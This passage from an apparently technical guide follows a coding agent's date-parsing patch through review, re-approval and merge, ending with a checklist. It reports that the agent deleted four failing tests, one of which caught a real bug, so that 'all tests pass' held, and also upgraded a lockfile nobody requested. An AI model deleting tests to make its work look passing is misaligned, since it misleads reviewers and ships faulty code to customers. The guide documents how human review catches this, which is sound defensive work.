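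So the upgrade is probably harmless, but nobody asked for it. The fix doesn't need it either, because the agent's new test passed when the host ran it on the patch with the old version. The reviewer asks the agent to restore `uv.lock` from the base commit. To prevent a repeat, the operator installs the team's version of uv in the sandbox and has the agent run its tests with `uv run --locked`, which stops with an error if the lockfile is out of date.

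### From 212 tests to 209

The agent made the claim "all tests pass" true by removing tests. The host records its test runs in in-toto's format for test results, which lists passed, warned and failed tests separately. A deleted test appears in none of these lists, but the gate compared the tests by name and found four missing and one new.

Deleting a test is sometimes justified. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on Java programs, which found that developers delete failing tests more often than they repair them, usually because the code under test no longer exists. Here the code still exists, so the reviewer opens each missing test.

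One of them expected 03/04/2026 to mean 4 March, which is the bug itself. The other three check dates that start with the year, such as 2026-04-03. The agent's main edit explains why these failed:

```
-    return parse(text).date()
+    return parse(text, dayfirst=True).date()
```

With this setting, dateutil correctly reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April. But it also swaps the day and month in dates that start with the year, so 2026-04-03 becomes 4 March. The agent had deleted the tests that caught this mistake, perhaps because it assumed that all four tests described the old behaviour. Whatever the reason, customers would get wrong bookings.

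Deleting tests isn't typical of agents' merged work. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. For changes of equal size, the odds of deleting tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high when an agent had taken part. But they studied only merged changes, so the figures don't measure how often agents delete tests in patches that reviewers send back.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* requires an explicit justification for any removed, renamed or skipped test before the review continues. The agent gave none, so the reviewer asks it to restore all four tests, change the expected date only in the one that described the bug, and make both formats work.

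### The second round

The developer returned the patch with these requests. The data manager had meanwhile approved it, because the suppliers' contracts do specify day-first dates. That approval couldn't release a patch that had failed a fixed check, and it lapsed when the agent submitted a new one:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Patch hash | `a91e` | `d4b8` |
| Files | 7 | 4 |
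| Changed lines | 140 | 61 |
| Original tests on the new code | 208 passed, 4 failed | 211 passed, 1 failed |
| Agent's version of the tests on the new code | 209 passed | 213 passed |
| Data manager's approval | Given for `a91e` | Void |

It was worth asking the data manager again, even though the rule about dates hadn't changed, because the gate can't distinguish a correction from a substitution. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could wait for an approval and add dangerous code just before the merge.

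If an automated reviewer in GitHub's agent workflows requested changes in the first round, that request also needs to be dismissed, because it can keep blocking the corrected patch. The `supersede-older-reviews` setting dismisses it once the same workflow has posted a new review, although GitHub describes this as best-effort.

The four remaining files are `docs/dates.md`, `src/bookings/dates.py`, `src/bookings/importer.py` and `tests/test_dates.py`. The core of the fix now treats the two formats separately:

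```
if re.match(r"\d{4}-", text):
    return datetime.fromisoformat(text).date()
return parse(text, dayfirst=True).date()
```

Only one of the original tests still fails, and it is the one that encoded the bug. The reviewer compares the test's new expected date with the user's request and accepts the change.

The 213 passing tests would mean little if none of them ran the new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,350 Python pull requests by agents. Existing tests ran only 27.0% of the executable lines that the agents changed, and in 64.8% of the pull requests the tests ran none of those lines. For this patch, the host's coverage tool shows that the tests ran every changed line in `src`.

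The reviewer still has to read the patch, since the maintainers in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* rejected many patches that had passed their tests. GitHub's guide gives a ten-minute plan for reading it. The reviewer first checks the file list and any changes to test or build settings, then searches the repository for duplicates of each new function. The reviewer spends the next three minutes tracing the most important change from input to output, which GitHub calls the step you can't skip. The last two minutes cover security and evidence, including a test that fails on the old code.

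Because this patch adds no new function, the reviewer searches for code that still reads dates without the corrected one and finds none. They follow one date from a supplier's file to the database, then try two inputs that the tests don't cover. The function reads a date with a time, `2026-04-03T09:30`, correctly. But it reads `04/25/2026` as 25 April instead of raising an error, because dateutil falls back to reading the month first when 25 can't be a month. If a supplier wrote every date with the month first, the function would read some correctly and others incorrectly, with no warning.

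The old code accepted such dates too, so the patch doesn't make this worse. The reviewer approves `d4b8` on base `7c20`, records the doubt and opens a separate task to reject dates in the wrong order. The data manager approves the same patch again.

### The main branch moves

When the applier looked up the main branch, it found `7f35` instead of `7c20`. A colleague had merged a page that exports bookings, with three tests. The new page calls the function that the patch changes. Both approvals were void because the base had moved.

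The host applied `d4b8` to the new base without conflicts and ran the tests on the merged files. All 216 passed. Both approvers saw the unchanged patch hash, the list of changes to the base and the new test results, then approved again without rereading the patch.

GitHub's rule is looser. *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes how an approval becomes stale if the merge base, the closest commit that both branches share, changes after the review. The approval usually survives if the new merge base brings in no new changes.

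The applier recomputed the patch hash, committed the patch on top of `7f35` and pushed it without forcing. The host then fetched the main branch and confirmed that its tree hash matched that of the tested files. A tree hash covers the name, mode and contents of every file, but not the commit's author, time or message, so it stays the same even if a server recreates the commit.

An incident at GitHub shows why this last comparison is worth making. GitHub (2026) reported that on 23 April its merge queue, which tests and merges approved changes in groups, mishandled groups of several pull requests that used the squash method, so later merges silently undid earlier ones. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. The main branches were wrong, but the changes were recoverable because Git still held every commit.

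Since 2023, GitHub has rejected a manual merge on a protected branch if its contents differ from the merge GitHub generates. That rule relies on GitHub's merge being correct, but in April GitHub's merge failed. A team that had tested the combined files itself could have noticed immediately that GitHub's result was different.

### How long each step took

| Step | Machine minutes | People's minutes |
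|---|---|---|
| Export, hashing and receipt | 1 | 0 |
| Checks of paths, files and text | 2 | 0 |
| First round of tests | 8 | 0 |
| First review | 0 | 15 |
| Agent's revision | 14 | 0 |
| Second export, checks and tests | 11 | 0 |
| Second review | 0 | 20 |
| Tests on the new base | 5 | 0 |
| Renewed approvals | 0 | 3 |
| Application and comparison | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 38 |

The table leaves out waiting time, which in most teams would be longer than the work itself. The developer spent 18 of the 20 minutes in the second review, which matches what the earlier formula gives for 61 lines.

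The gate could have saved the first 15 minutes by returning the patch as soon as it found the link. But then nobody would have told the agent which of the four deleted tests was wrong, and the next patch could have contained the same mistake.

### Checklist

1. Stop the sandbox, copy the files out and compute the patch on the host.
2. Store the bundle where the agent can't reach it, hash it and sign the receipt.
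3. List every path with its mode. Refuse any path or link that leads out of the repository.
4. Hold changes to protected files, including lockfiles, for a separate answer.
5. Scan the patch, report and log for secrets, hidden text and hostile code.
6. Return a patch that is too large or combines several tasks.
7. Run the original tests on the old code and then on the new code.
8. Run the agent's tests on both versions. Compare all tests by name, and check that they ran the changed lines.
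9. Compare each claim in the agent's report with the patch, the log and the test results.
10. Confirm that no approver requested the change and that someone has agreed to maintain it.
11. Read the user's request first, then the exceptions, the patch and the agent's report.
12. For each exception, look for evidence that separates a harmless cause from a harmful one. Never waive a fixed refusal.
13. Trace the most important change from input to output, and try a case that the tests don't cover.
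14. Approve the patch, return it with specific requests, reject it or escalate it. Record any remaining doubt.
15. If the patch changes, void every approval and start again at step 1. Read the changes since the last round as well as the whole patch.
16. Before applying the patch, recompute its hash and look up the main branch. If the branch has moved, test the merged files and renew the approvals.
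17. Apply the patch in a clean checkout and push without forcing.
18. Compare the files on the main branch with the files that passed the tests.
19. Keep the bundle, the receipts and the decisions, and open a task for each remaining doubt.
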